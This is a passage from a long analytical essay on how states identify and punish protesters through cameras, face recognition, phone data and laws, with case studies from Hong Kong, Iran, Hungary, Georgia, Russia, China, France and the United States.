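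Some cases depended on video. After protesters tied up and attacked a mainland journalist at the airport in August 2019, a judge convicted three people whom he could identify in media footage. He acquitted a fourth because the footage was not clear enough, according to Wong's *Hong Kong protests*. This is the clearest case of poor footage leading to an acquittal, although Wong doesn't say whether the cause was a mask, the distance or the lighting.

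A poor match with footage did not always protect people. On 21 July 2019 a mob, many in white shirts, attacked people at Yuen Long metro station. A judge acquitted a transport worker because his face differed from an attacker's in the footage. The South China Morning Post reports that the Court of Appeal called this conclusion perverse because the judge had not fully considered the circumstantial evidence, and the judge later convicted the worker. Courts also convicted other members of the mob because they shared the attackers' purpose of beating up people wearing black. Black was the protesters' uniform, so it also made them easy for a hostile crowd to find.

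Phones are the hardest source to assess. Police broke into nearly 4,000 devices belonging to detainees and suspects between June and November 2019, according to figures from the security secretary reported in Quartz. They used forensic software from the Israeli company Cellebrite and the Swedish company MSAB. They also used unusually broad warrants that covered every digital device in a room at police headquarters, where the police themselves had put the phones.

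Police obtained hundreds of messages from the activist Joshua Wong's iPhone, which had a four-digit passcode. They failed to open the Google phone of Agnes Chow, whom they had arrested alongside him. A locked phone could protect its owner's contacts only if the software available at the time couldn't get past the lock.

A security expert who had trained Hong Kong police told Quartz that officers could use a phone to identify the people who ran or belonged to a Telegram group and then investigate them by other means. Officers would not have to reveal where the names came from unless they used the data in court. Court records therefore can't show how many cases began with a clue from a friend's phone, even though they can show that phones mattered in a particular case.

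The other gaps are just as large. The police have not said how many masked people they tried and failed to identify, and those people do not appear in any court record. It is also unknown how many protesters the police identified but chose not to prosecute. Most marchers were never arrested, but most would probably have escaped arrest without masks too. The records do show that masks and black clothes gave little protection to people caught at the scene, and that after 2021 wearing them could make a conviction more likely.

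### SmartView

The police have since built a camera network called SmartView. They began installing cameras in April 2024, and by the end of 2025 they had put up about 5,000 and connected about 6,000 belonging to other government departments and organisations, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Development of the Territory-wide Closed-Circuit Television System under the “SmartView” programme* (2026). They plan to have about 60,000 cameras in 2028 and to add another 6,500 by 2031.

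The expansion will cost about HK$4.07 billion (around US$520 million) to build and at least HK$73 million a year to run. The police expect it to save less than HK$20 million a year in staff time. They are paying mainly to be able to follow people and vehicles that they would otherwise lose.

Officials approached face recognition gradually. In July 2025 a police officer said it could start once the central system was ready, according to RTHK's *Police eye year-end facial recognition use in CCTVs* (2025). In October the security secretary, Chris Tang, told lawmakers that the technology would "naturally be applied to people", according to the Jamaica Observer (2025). In February 2026 the police commissioner, Joe Chow, said that technical issues, the law and public acceptance still had to be settled, but he thought attitudes had changed since 20 or 30 years ago, when society broadly opposed street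 cameras, according to RTHK's *Police hope to adopt CCTV facial recognition this year* (2026).

The police switched on face recognition across the network on 16 November 2026, according to Blick's *À Hong Kong, l’IA scrute les visages dans l’espace public* (2026). *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026), a digest of local news reports, says that at a briefing earlier that month, officers said they lacked the computing power to match faces constantly on every camera, but could do so around the clock on particular cameras. An officer can search past footage for a suspect's face, or set an alert for when a person next appears. In a trial in October, the system helped police find a missing person in their eighties within an hour and a half of the report.

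The police told the state-run Global Times that only a few trained officers can use face recognition, that a supervisor must approve each use, and that officers check whatever the system flags. Zhao (2026), in *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, also reports that the network's purposes include national security and public order. The approval rule limits casual searches, but it would not stop the police from searching for protesters if their superiors wanted them to.

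The police credit SmartView with helping to solve 2,192 cases and arrest 2,831 people by the end of October 2026, up from 899 cases by January. Nearly all of these results came before the system used face recognition. The totals don't measure how often SmartView misses people, and its performance against a masked crowd is unknown because Hong Kong has had no mass protest since the launch.

The storage rules may matter most to future protesters. The police normally delete footage after about a month but keep face-recognition data for up to 180 days. Some local reports describe this data as a record of times and places, but one says it includes pictures of faces. If the police keep data only on people they have already searched for, the system would hold nothing on other marchers after about a month. If they keep a template of every face the system processes, they could identify someone in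 June and look up where that person had been since the winter. Cameras in the first shopping malls could join the network by the end of 2026.

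## Iran, 2022 to 2026

Unlike Hong Kong's protesters, Iranian women who gave up the compulsory headscarf did not try to hide their identities from the police. They walked and drove bareheaded past cameras, and by 2026 the authorities had largely stopped confronting them on the streets of Tehran. But when crowds, including some masked protesters, demanded the government's overthrow in January 2026, its security forces killed thousands of people within days.

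### Cameras, number plates and text messages

Iran's penal code makes it a crime for a woman to appear in public without "Islamic hijab" but doesn't precisely define the term, according to CP24's *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab*. In September 2022 the morality police detained Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old, for allegedly wearing her headscarf improperly, and she died in custody. Protests spread across the country. Women took off their headscarves and waved them, and many never put them back on. A UN mission later documented 551 deaths in the protests, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian judiciary cracks down on hijab compliance*.

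BBC's *‘Your car will be confiscated’* reports that in April 2023 the national police chief announced a "smart" programme that would use surveillance cameras to find women who were not wearing a hijab. According to The National (2023), the penalties for women in cars were a warning text for the first offence, confiscation of the car for the second and a court case for the third. Amnesty International (2023) reviewed screenshots of texts in which police threatened two women in Esfahan province with fines, confiscation and prosecution.

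The texts went to the owners of the vehicles, according to IranWire. If a camera or a passing officer spots uncovered hair through a car window, police can trace the registered owner from the number plate without recognising a face. The owner may not be the woman in the car, but that can help the police by pressuring owners to enforce the rule on their passengers. Blout, a historian of Iranian media, quotes a text to a driver for Snapp, a ride-hailing service like Uber. It gave the place and minute at which someone had been unveiled in his car, and warned that police would impound the car for 15 days if it happened again. Many Snapp drivers now refuse to pick up women without headscarves.

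The police also recruited informers through an app called Nazer. The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission obtained a copy of the app (*Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission*, 2025). Police officers and state-vetted members of the public can enter a vehicle's number plate with the place, date and time of the offence. The app flags the vehicle to the police and immediately sends its owner a warning. An update in September 2024 extended the app to taxis, ambulances and public transport.

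The evidence for other tools is weaker, partly because Iran has never let the UN investigators into the country. They found that the state had used drones in April 2024 to look for bareheaded women in Tehran and the south. They also wrote that a university in Tehran had "reportedly" installed face recognition at its gate that month to check on women students. Pedestrians have also received texts, some of which Blout attributes to devices that imitate a mobile phone mast to make nearby phones reveal their identity numbers. Her example, a woman who got a text within fifteen minutes of walking bareheaded across a square in Isfahan, is a composite of two people whom a human rights group had described.

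### Did Iran use face recognition in 2022?

According to Blout, experts disagree about whether Iran used face recognition during the 2022 protests. Iran certainly had the software, however. *Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026) uses leaked contracts to show that Iranian companies began acquiring FindFace, a Russian product, in August 2019. A licence from November 2020 cost about €80,000 and covered searches of recorded pictures and video, with a capacity of 100 million faces. A 2021 contract, for about €180,000, covered live recognition on 200 cameras. An internal document from the Iranian reseller confirms that two of the country's security agencies used the software.

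In the summer of 2022, shortly before Amini's death, the authorities announced that they would use face recognition in public places, particularly to monitor women's clothes. This does not prove that they used it on the protesters that autumn. Individual cases are also hard to interpret. A bank's camera filmed a man called Mansur handing out leaflets for the protest movement, and security forces used the footage to trace his 13-year-old daughter to her school. Software may have identified him, or an officer or informer who knew him may have done so.

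The texts of 2023 don't settle the question either, since number plates are enough to explain most of them.

### A million texts and two thousand cars

In June 2023 a police spokesman gave figures for the programme's first two months. Amnesty International reports the police's dates for this period as 15 April to 14 June, although Blout and some other writers describe it as three months.

| Police action | Number | Warning texts per action |
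|---|---|---|
| Warning texts | 991,176 | 1 |
| Texts ordering owners to keep a car off the road for a set time | 133,174 | 7 |
| "Repeat offenders" referred to court | over 4,000 | about 250 |
| Cars confiscated | 2,000 | about 500 |

Each day the police sent about 16,000 warnings but confiscated only 33 cars and sent about 66 people to court. Warnings took almost no effort, whereas confiscations and prosecutions took up officers, car pounds and judges. The orders to keep a car off the road took no more effort than warnings but deprived owners of their cars for a while, so the number of people penalized was far higher than the 2,000 confiscations.

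These ratios don't measure a woman's chance of punishment, because they are based on the number of texts sent. L'Orient Today reported the figure as "more than a million women", but one vehicle owner could receive several texts, and many owners were presumably husbands, fathers or taxi drivers. If each owner received four texts on average, about 250,000 owners received them, and the number of court referrals equals 1.6 per cent of owners, compared with 0.4 per cent of texts. The figures also exclude women whom no camera or informer noticed.

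The figures also come from the start of the programme, when few people had had time to offend twice. Amnesty International reports that police had confiscated tens of thousands of women's cars by March 2024. Iran doesn't publish national prosecution figures, but in January 2024 the police chief of one province, Qom, reported 1,986 criminal cases since the previous March, according to Amnesty.

### The stalled law and the bare heads

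In 2024 parliament approved a much harsher law, with penalties of up to ten years in prison and fines of up to about $12,000. It was due to take effect on 13 December. The next day the Supreme National Security Council, a body of Iran's top political and military leaders, announced that it had suspended the law for review. President Masoud Pezeshkian, who had promised in his campaign to ease enforcement, still hadn't signed it by March 2026, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026).

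Blout writes that by the third anniversary of Amini's death, in September 2025, women were going without headscarves in unprecedented numbers. In June 2026 Kaviani's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* reported that the patrols had largely vanished and that uncovered hair was common, though the change was uneven. Women in Tehran had begun to go out in shorts and crop tops. *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes a woman in her thirties who went bareheaded to a government office, where officials normally enforce the rule strictly. Most such accounts come from Tehran, some from its richer northern districts, so they are a poor guide to smaller towns.

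The women's mass defiance of the hijab rule involved no obfuscation, because they had to show their hair to break it. Many drove cars that the police could trace, and some posted videos of themselves riding scooters through Shiraz and Isfahan. The state could often identify them, so any safety in numbers came from its inability or unwillingness to punish them all.

Visibility may also have helped the defiance spread. A woman deciding whether to leave her headscarf at home could see how many others had done so and what happened to them, while someone feeding false data into a database cannot see who else is doing it.

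### Cafes, universities and employers

The state found it easier to pressure people with a fixed address and something to lose, such as business owners. It closed at least 50 cafes, restaurants and other businesses between June and October 2025 for serving women without headscarves, according to the UN Human Rights Council. On 19 July 2026 alone it shut at least seven in Tehran. *Iran tightens social control with crackdown on cafes* (Haghighat, 2026) reports that a later closure of several cafes in one park put at least 200 people out of work. One closure can make other owners turn away women without headscarves, without the police having to confront any of the women.

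Amnesty found that universities had suspended or expelled women or barred them from final exams, and that other institutions had refused them banking and public transport, according to Rudaw's *Iran intensifies crackdown on women defying hijab laws*. The UN investigators found that the state was also extending restrictions on women's access to jobs and health care. The state can enforce these penalties without police patrols because a lecturer, a bank clerk or an employer already knows the woman's name.

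But Tehran has as many as 4,000 cafes, so even this method reaches only a small share of them at a time. One cafe owner complained to Haghighat that the government expected him to keep out women who walked freely in the street outside. He thought the headscarf was an excuse for closing his cafe, and he may have been right. Newspapers close to the government have called cafes gathering places for protesters, and several cafes closed in support of the strikes of December 2025. The owner of Saedinia, one of the chains that closed, received a prison sentence of twelve and a half years. Cafe closures are therefore an unreliable measure of how strictly the state enforces the headscarf.

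Well-known women also remained at risk, because a government that can't punish every woman can still make an example of a famous one. In June 2026 a court sentenced the singer Parastoo Ahmadi and eight colleagues to 74 lashes each over a concert she streamed online with her hair and shoulders bare.

### Why the police held back

Blout quotes a journalist on why the women had not been arrested en masse: "There are just too many of them." Officials give other reasons. Gholam Ali Haddad Adel, the father-in-law of Iran's new supreme leader, said in September 2026 that the state could not deal with the headscarf as it should "because of wartime conditions". Israel and the United States had attacked Iran on 28 February and killed the previous leader, Ali Khamenei. American sanctions and a naval blockade were pushing the economy towards collapse, according to The Korea Times, and leaders wanted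 to avoid provoking the public. The new head of the Basij, a pro-government militia, told his commanders to handle the issue without harming internal cohesion.

The war can't be the original cause of the leniency, because the Security Council suspended the harsher law in December 2024, six months before Israel's twelve-day war with Iran and more than a year before the attack of February 2026. Economic trouble goes back further, but it doesn't explain the leniency by itself, since fines bring in money. Blout mentions that some observers think the texts served partly to raise revenue.

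Fear of unrest fits the timing better. The arrest of one woman had set off the protests of 2022, and any new arrest could do the same. War and economic crisis probably made that risk harder to accept, so they may have added to this fear rather than been separate causes. The Korea Times carried an Associated Press report in which an activist in Tehran said, "They are afraid of protests." The country's leaders also disagreed. Pezeshkian asked publicly whether he should force his daughter to cover her hair.

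The number of women mattered on either account, because it made punishing them all impractical and a backlash more likely if the police tried. The evidence for the leaders' motives is mostly their public remarks, and a politician under pressure from hardliners has an obvious reason to blame the war. If the police still left women alone during a lasting peace, after the blockade had also ended, the case that their numbers protect them would be much stronger.

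By the autumn of 2026 that protection looked less secure. In late September the head of the judiciary demanded an end to "abnormality and nudity", though "with prudence and judgment". In October the authorities extended their campaign to theatres, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran targets cafes, theaters in widening hijab and cultural crackdown*. IranWire's *Police Shut Down Local Cafes in Baharestan {Iran} Over Mandated Hijab* (2026) reports that in November police in Baharestan County sealed three coffee houses and threatened to close seven other businesses.

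### The protests of December 2025 and January 2026

On 28 December 2025 merchants in Tehran's markets shut their shops in protest at inflation and the collapse of the currency. Within two weeks demonstrations had reached all 31 provinces, and many protesters were calling for an end to the Islamic Republic. They were the largest protests since the 1979 revolution, according to the UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026).

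On the evening of 8 January, as millions of people took to the streets, the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines. The killing increased sharply soon afterwards. On 9 January the national security council reportedly ordered forces to crack down "without any restraint". Witnesses told the UN investigators they had seen security forces fire shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns at crowds in and around Tehran. The commander of the police special forces said his officers had used no firearms.

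The blackout kept people from learning what was happening in the next city, prevented most witnesses from sending out video, and made the dead very hard to count.

| Who made the estimate | Deaths | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation of Martyrs and Veterans, an official Iranian body | 3,117 | 21 January 2026 |
| HRANA, a US-registered human rights news agency | 6,221 confirmed, 17,091 under investigation | 28 January |
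| A human rights organisation cited by the UN Human Rights Council | over 7,000 | by early March |
| Iran International, an opposition-leaning broadcaster in London | at least 12,000 | 13 January |
| Estimates summarised by the UK government | about 12,000 to 20,000 | mid-January |
| Early estimates cited by Abdelilah and Métézeau | over 30,000 | published 3 March |

The highest figure is about ten times the lowest, and the lowest includes members of the security forces. HRANA confirms each death individually, which is slow and likely to miss people during a blackout. If every case it was investigating proved to be a death, its total would exceed 23,000. Iran International says its figure came from sources inside the security council and the president's office, but outsiders can't check those sources. Abdelilah and Métézeau don't explain how anyone arrived at 30,000. A toll of around 7,000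 therefore has the best support among the independent figures, but the true number could be much higher.

The shooting emptied the streets quickly. Two American research institutes that track the unrest logged 116 protests in their update of 9 January, 22 on 11 January and none on 14 January. The blackout hid some protests from them, but witnesses also described quiet streets, armed patrols and checkpoints.

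### Finding people afterwards

State media said on 16 January that the authorities had arrested "thousands" of people. HRANA counted 42,324 arrests by 28 January, and a rights organisation that the UN Human Rights Council considers credible put the number above 50,000 by mid-February. The judiciary said on 17 February that it had referred 10,538 people for prosecution, whereas Hong Kong's authorities prosecuted 2,899 people in more than three years. Iran is far bigger, but it also moved faster by denying detainees lawyers of their choice and extracting confessions. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed 139 confessions that state media had broadcast.

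Early in the protests, some Iranians received texts telling them that the state had noted their "presence at illegal gatherings". Researchers concluded that the government had most likely used location data from the recipients' phones, according to The Irish Times' *Iran turns to digital surveillance tools to track down protesters*. Iranians must register their phones and SIM cards, so the authorities can link each phone to a name.

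Witness statements and state media reports reviewed by Human Rights Watch indicate that security forces also went through footage from street cameras and drones. Private owners of security cameras across the country share live footage with the government. Officers came for many protesters at home, days after the protests. A researcher told The New York Times, whose article The Irish Times republished, that the government ends up with a long list of names and can visit each person a month or two after the event.

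Officers found other people without using advanced technology. They stopped cars at checkpoints, searched passengers' phones and raided hospitals. Some wounded people stayed away from hospitals because of the raids. Milad Ebrahimi, a protester in the Kurdish town of Kamyaran, did not seek hospital treatment for a gunshot wound because he feared arrest, but the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, arrested him at home on 1 February.

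Iranian agencies probably used some form of face recognition after the protests. People who had been questioned and a government security official told reporters that interrogators had relied on face recognition and phone data. Some people said the software had wrongly identified them. Nobody has shown which product the interrogators used, how many protesters it identified, or how often it was wrong. The contracts prove that Iran owned FindFace. Nima Fatemi, an Iranian cybersecurity researcher, assumes that it was operating in January because the state needed every resource it had, but Abdelilah and Métézeau say this is impossible to verify on the ground.

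### What a mask could do

The protesters who smashed surveillance cameras covered their faces with surgical masks, scarves or hoods. In a video from Shirvan, in the north-east, one climbs a pole and knocks a camera to pieces while a crowd cheers. Covering their faces probably made the protesters harder to identify from the footage. In the 2021 FindFace demonstration, the software indicates whether each passer-by in a Tehran metro station is wearing a surgical mask. This shows that it can detect a mask, but not how well it can recognise the person wearing one.

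Masks did not stop protesters from being tracked through their phones. Protesters who left their phones at home avoided that risk, but could still be stopped at a checkpoint, reported by a neighbour, or filmed by a camera near their home. Nobody has published figures comparing arrests of masked and unmasked protesters, so it is unknown how much masks protected people in January.

The law also made anonymity within the crowd less useful. On 10 January the prosecutor general declared that every protester had committed "enmity against God", which can carry the death penalty. On that view, prosecutors need only show that the defendant was there, and don't have to identify which masked protester burned a vehicle.

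Masks gave no protection against gunfire, because a soldier can shoot into a crowd without identifying anyone in it. Members of the security forces also hid their faces, according to the UN investigators, who analysed a video of armed men with covered faces patrolling residential streets and ordering people indoors.

### Bare heads and hostile crowds

The state's response depended more on the threat to its power than on the headscarf itself. In 2022, security forces killed hundreds of people who protested in large crowds after Amini's death. A woman who went shopping bareheaded a year later was far more likely to receive a text than to be killed. The crowds were an immediate threat to the rulers' hold on power, unlike a bare head, and by January 2026 many protesters were openly demanding the rulers' removal. During the war, state media even showed women without headscarves at pro-government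 rallies, including one who carried the Iranian flag and said she was proud of her husband in the military.

The women were also harder to punish than the January protesters. They were spread across streets, offices and cafes every day, so the police would have had to stop them one at a time, and any of those encounters could have led to another death like Mahsa Amini's. The January protesters gathered in large groups, which armed units could attack all at once.

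A shortage of judges seems a less likely explanation for the restraint towards women. In the weeks after the protests began, the judiciary referred about 200 people a day for prosecution, roughly three times the rate of headscarf referrals in the spring of 2023. Courts could apparently have handled more headscarf cases if the rulers had been willing to accept the same haste and public anger, though the courts could never have tried every woman without a scarf.

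In January the state did not have to rely on courts, and its enforcement capacity did not limit how many unidentified people it could shoot. If two million people took part, 7,000 deaths would mean about one for every 290 protesters, and 30,000 would mean one for every 67. Most protesters would have survived in either case, but the danger was great enough to keep people at home.

The killings may have indirectly helped the women who went bareheaded afterwards, since leaders who had barely survived one uprising had a strong reason not to provoke another. But hardliners increasingly describe these women as enemies too. In August 2026 a senior cleric in Mashhad portrayed them as a force that the United States could use against Iran, and in September a newspaper overseen by the supreme leader called the removal of headscarves a "security threat". If the rulers come to agree, the police will be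 able to identify many of the women from the records they already have of the cars the women were in and the phones they carried.

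## Hungary, Georgia, Russia, China, France and the United States

Iran's rulers tolerated bareheaded women but shot at crowds, though both groups were large. Protests in six other countries varied in how much people hid and what the police could see. The table summarizes each case.

| Country | What people hid | What the state could see | Whom it punished | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
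| Hungary, 2025–26 | Almost nothing | Faces in police footage | Organisers, whom it charged | Crowd size, courts, a new government |
| Georgia, 2024–25 | Faces, especially at first | Faces on street cameras | Marchers, with fines and later jail | Penalties that were cheap to repeat |
| Russia, 2019–24 | Very little | Faces in the metro | Known activists, often before they protested | Police caught people one at a time |
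| China, 2022 | Faces, and the message on their signs | Phones, faces and chat apps | A small share of participants | Phone records, and a change of policy |
| France, autumn 2026 | Little, in many cases | Street cameras, drones, protesters' own videos | Nearly 1,000 people arrested in one day | Police numbers and local bans |
| United States, 2025–26 | Faces, on both sides | Faces scanned with a phone | Mainly immigrants, and some protesters | Still in dispute |

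### Hungary

On 18 March 2025 Hungary's parliament voted 136 to 27 to ban Pride marches and let police use face recognition on people who attended them, according to the Washington Blade (2025). The ban relied on a 2021 law that restricted what children could see about homosexuality and changing sex. Marchers risked fines of up to €500, and organisers risked up to a year in prison.

Hungarian police can take a face from any recording and send it to a system run by the Ministry of Energy, according to a paper that three rights groups wrote for a UN investigator (Háttér Society, Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Hungarian Helsinki Committee, *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur*, 2025). The software compares the face with a national register and returns the five closest matches, and an officer picks a suspect from them. Police can do this almost live by opening a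 case during a march, or they can search the footage later. When the Civil Liberties Union asked how often the system identified the wrong person, the police said they did not collect such figures.

Covering one's face at any assembly, even a lawful one, was already a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. A marcher who wore a mask to avoid a €500 fine therefore risked prison. Marching unmasked was safer, provided that enough people joined in. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and two partner groups told people that Pride would be less risky for everyone if more of them attended.

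Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, announced that the city would hold the march as a municipal event, which he said the police had no power to ban. The crowd on 28 June 2025 numbered more than 200,000 according to Ellerton's *Charges Dropped Against Budapest Mayor Over 2025 Pride Parade* (2026), and 300,000 according to ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026). ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* reports that observers spotted face-recognition vans at the Budapest march and at a later one in Pécs. But the authorities announced that they would not open cases against the Budapest marchers.

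A rough calculation suggests that identifying the marchers was not the main obstacle to fining them. If officers had to check five candidates for each of 200,000 people, at 30 seconds per candidate, the work would have taken about 8,300 hours, or less than five years for one officer. Handling the fines, at an hour each, would have taken about another 110 officer-years. That is a lot for a petty offence, but the government could have spread the work over many months or fined only a few thousand people. The law also let it collect unpaid fines as taxes after 30 days. Hungary's leaders probably held back because fining so many peaceful people less than a year before an election would have been very unpopular.

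Prosecutors pursued the organisers instead. They charged Karácsony in January 2026 and, in February, Géza Buzás-Hábel, who had organised the march in Pécs the previous October. About 10,000 people had attended that march, a small fraction of the Budapest crowd, but ILGA-Europe's timeline doesn't record any fines for its participants either. In both cases prosecutors asked for a fine without a trial, but in March the courts suspended the cases and asked the Constitutional Court whether the ban was valid.

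In April 2026 the EU's top court ruled that the 2021 law violated EU law. Péter Magyar replaced Viktor Orbán as prime minister in May, and prosecutors dropped the case against Karácsony on 4 June, according to Reuters' *Hungarian prosecutors drop charges against Budapest mayor for organising Pride march* (2026). Ellerton reports that they dropped it because, after the EU ruling, the facts in the indictment no longer amounted to a crime. The same reasoning should apply to Buzás-Hábel.

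The powers remained in law after the government that created them left office. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reports that police accepted the Pride march planned for 27 June 2026, but nine days before it the ban was still law and officers could still use face recognition for any petty offence. On 13 October parliament voted by 139 to 51 to reform the 2021 law. Bayer's *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (2026) reports that human rights advocates praised the vote but still saw important gaps. In a 2025 report published by PBS, Tamás Dombos of Háttér Society had warned that a government could use face recognition against any protest it chose to call unlawful.

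### Georgia

Unlike Hungary's government, Georgia's fined people who had marched. In November 2024 it suspended talks on joining the European Union, and crowds began gathering every night outside parliament on Rustaveli Avenue in Tbilisi. Many wore masks and goggles, partly to protect themselves from tear gas, and some pointed lasers or fireworks at the police. In December parliament banned face coverings, lasers and fireworks at demonstrations. It set a fine of 2,000 lari for wearing a mask and raised the fine for blocking a road from 500 to 5,000 lari, about $1,800.

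The larger fine exceeded two months' average pay. Many people learned of their fines only after they had gone home, because officers had identified them from camera footage. Rights groups say the police used face recognition to match the footage with official photographs. Officers could also have recognised regular protesters without the software, and a fine notice does not show which method they used.

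Fines like these let the police penalize more people, because they don't have to arrest anyone, and a protester who returns the next night can be fined again. Five fines for blocking a road come to about a year's average pay. Iran's text messages about headscarf violations were just as easy to send, but most were only warnings.

The two bans also reinforced each other. Protesters on the road with uncovered faces risked a 5,000-lari fine if a camera identified them. A mask made them harder to identify, but officers could see it and stop them on the spot. Officers could not stop everyone in a large crowd, so a mask might still have been worth wearing, but the risk of being stopped grew as the nightly protests shrank, often to a few hundred people.

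The fines did not end the protests, and in October 2025 parliament replaced them with jail. People who covered their faces or blocked a road faced up to 15 days in detention, organisers faced up to 20, and repeat offenders could go to prison for a year. Prosecutors soon brought the first cases against repeat offenders. Some protesters moved to the pavement to avoid being charged with blocking a road, but in December 2025 parliament extended the restrictions to pavements. Small groups were still protesting a year after the first night. Coming back regularly makes it harder to single out one person in an anonymous crowd, but it had become the quickest way to accumulate penalties.

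### Russia

Moscow's police have used face recognition to stop people before they reach a protest. The city's metro cameras compare passengers with a watchlist, and an officer at the station can detain someone within minutes of an alert. In 2023 Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that face-recognition cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Some were on their way to demonstrations, and others were travelling on a public holiday when the police expected trouble. Officers often released them a few hours later, after the event was over.

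A crowd cannot protect people who are still on their way to it. An activist on the metro passes through a narrow gate alone, in good light and close to a camera. These conditions are much better for facial recognition than those on a street in Essex, where half of the actors on the watchlist passed a police van without an alert. The watchlist can also be short, because the police mainly want people they have detained before, and they already have good photographs of them. Someone the police identify at one protest may therefore find it hard to reach the next.

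The best-documented case involved a lone protester. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist, and someone posted pictures of him online. Police arrested him in the metro a week later, and a court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration using such an object. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Russian law did not require the police to record their use of face recognition, so the judges had to infer that use from how quickly officers had found him and from the government's failure to deny it.

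Russia had already left the Council of Europe, the body to which the court belongs, and the ruling did not stop the practice. After the funeral of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in March 2024, police detained several mourners they had reportedly identified from camera footage. Russian law forbids people to hide their faces at public events, so masks were not much of an option. By then, long prison sentences for criticising the war in Ukraine had also made large protests very rare, so the cameras alone do not explain why so few people protested.

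### China

In November 2022 a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Urumqi, and many Chinese people blamed COVID-19 restrictions for trapping the victims. Crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities protested by holding up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for a censor to delete or a prosecutor to quote, though people knew what they meant. Most protesters also wore masks, which the pandemic had made normal.

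Some took further precautions. One Beijing protester told The New York Times he had worn a balaclava and goggles, hidden in bushes and changed his jacket when he thought plainclothes officers were following him. He got home without being stopped. The police called him the next day because they had detected his phone near the protest. About twenty minutes later, three officers were at his door, although he had not told them where he lived.

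The protester's disguise may have kept the cameras from identifying him, and changing his jacket apparently shook off the officers following him, but the police still traced him through his phone. China requires real names for SIM cards, so the police could list the phones near the protest and call their owners. The list must also have included residents and people out for dinner, but calling them took little effort, and officers could question people about their friends. In Beijing and Shanghai, police also stopped people in the street and searched their phones for foreign apps such as Telegram.

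Chinese Human Rights Defenders, a monitoring group, estimated that the police had detained more than a hundred people. They included Cao Zhixin, an editor at a Beijing publisher, who had recorded a video asking for help in case she disappeared. The authorities released her and several friends on bail in April 2023. They treated people who preserved a record of the protests more harshly. In January 2025 a court sentenced Chen Pinlin to three and a half years in prison for a documentary about the protests.

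The Chinese government abandoned most of its COVID-19 restrictions on 7 December 2022, less than two weeks after the largest protests. The virus was already spreading out of control and the economy was suffering, so the protesters may only have hastened the decision. But the concession shows that a state can track down protesters and still give them much of what they asked for.

### France

French protesters in the autumn of 2026 did much of their organising in public. The movement began at a secondary school in Créteil on 21 September, over teacher shortages, decaying buildings and university admissions. According to *France's Protests Reveal Europe's Expanding Surveillance of Dissent* (Mushro, 2026), it joined with the "yellow vests", a movement against the cost of living, on 17 October, and the Interior Ministry counted 550,000 people at 110 marches. The protesters coordinated with an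 online map on which anyone could mark a roundabout, toll booth or fuel depot to block.

Mushro contrasts this with Tsunami Democràtic, a 2019 Catalan movement. A newcomer could activate its app only by scanning a code from an existing member. The app put people in small local groups and revealed the location of each action only shortly beforehand. This gave the police less information in advance but didn't prevent surveillance. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, later found that spyware had targeted at least 65 people connected with Catalan independence. A terrorism investigation into the movement lasted nearly five years before it ended on procedural grounds.

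French authorities have also placed spyware on organisers' phones and had apps taken down, according to Mushro. Spyware can read a message on the phone itself, so encryption doesn't protect it. But spyware has to infect phones one at a time, so it works much better against a few hundred organisers than against half a million marchers.

Mushro also describes cameras with software that scans crowds for violent events. A 2023 French law, passed for the Paris Olympics, allowed police to try software that detects things such as crowd surges, abandoned objects and weapons, but not faces. Masks don't protect people against this kind of software because it works without identifying anyone. Officers can go where it detects something and arrest whoever is there.

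The police have other ways to identify people. *Censure et surveillance partout, justice nulle part* (2026), by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, describes how officers can draw on footage from street cameras, shop cameras and drones, and on thousands of videos that protesters posted themselves. They can compare faces from this footage with a national file of police records, which may include people whom the police questioned but never prosecuted. Citing the news site Disclose, the group says that police used face recognition on this file up to a million times in 2024, or about 2,700 times a day. Mass arrests may therefore also help the police at later protests by adding photographs to the file.

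On 24 October the government deployed 70,000 officers. Deleurence (2026) reports in *Manifestations du 24 octobre* that many cities banned demonstrations in their centres and that Montpellier imposed a curfew on unaccompanied minors. President Emmanuel Macron had advised against any demonstrations in the coming days. Two legal associations asked France's highest administrative court to intervene, arguing that he could not order a general ban.

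The ministry counted 410,000 marchers that day, a quarter fewer than the week before, while the CGT trade union counted nearly 800,000 and saw no decline, according to Yaktu's *Le 24 octobre, la mobilisation nationale se poursuit* (2026). Police arrested almost 1,000 people, or 0.24 per cent of the ministry's figure and about 0.13 per cent of the union's. Officers presumably made most of these arrests on the spot, when a mask gives little protection. The government prepared another 70,000 officers for 31 October, according to Euronews' *France to deploy 70,000 officers as it preps for Halloween protests* (2026). Police may still be working through the footage, so it is too early to know how many marchers they will identify from it.

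### The United States

Officers from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) can identify people in the street with an app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points a phone at someone's face or fingers, and the app searches government records. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025), based on emails leaked to the news site 404 Media, reports that the app's sources include the system that checks travellers' faces at the border and a system that holds pictures of people on whom the border agency keeps adverse information.

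The app lets officers identify people they stop, even those who refuse to answer questions. Illinois and Chicago said in a January 2026 lawsuit that officers had already used it more than 100,000 times. According to government documents published by 404 Media, people may not refuse a scan, and the agency keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of American citizens. In one Oregon case, the app gave two different names for the same woman.

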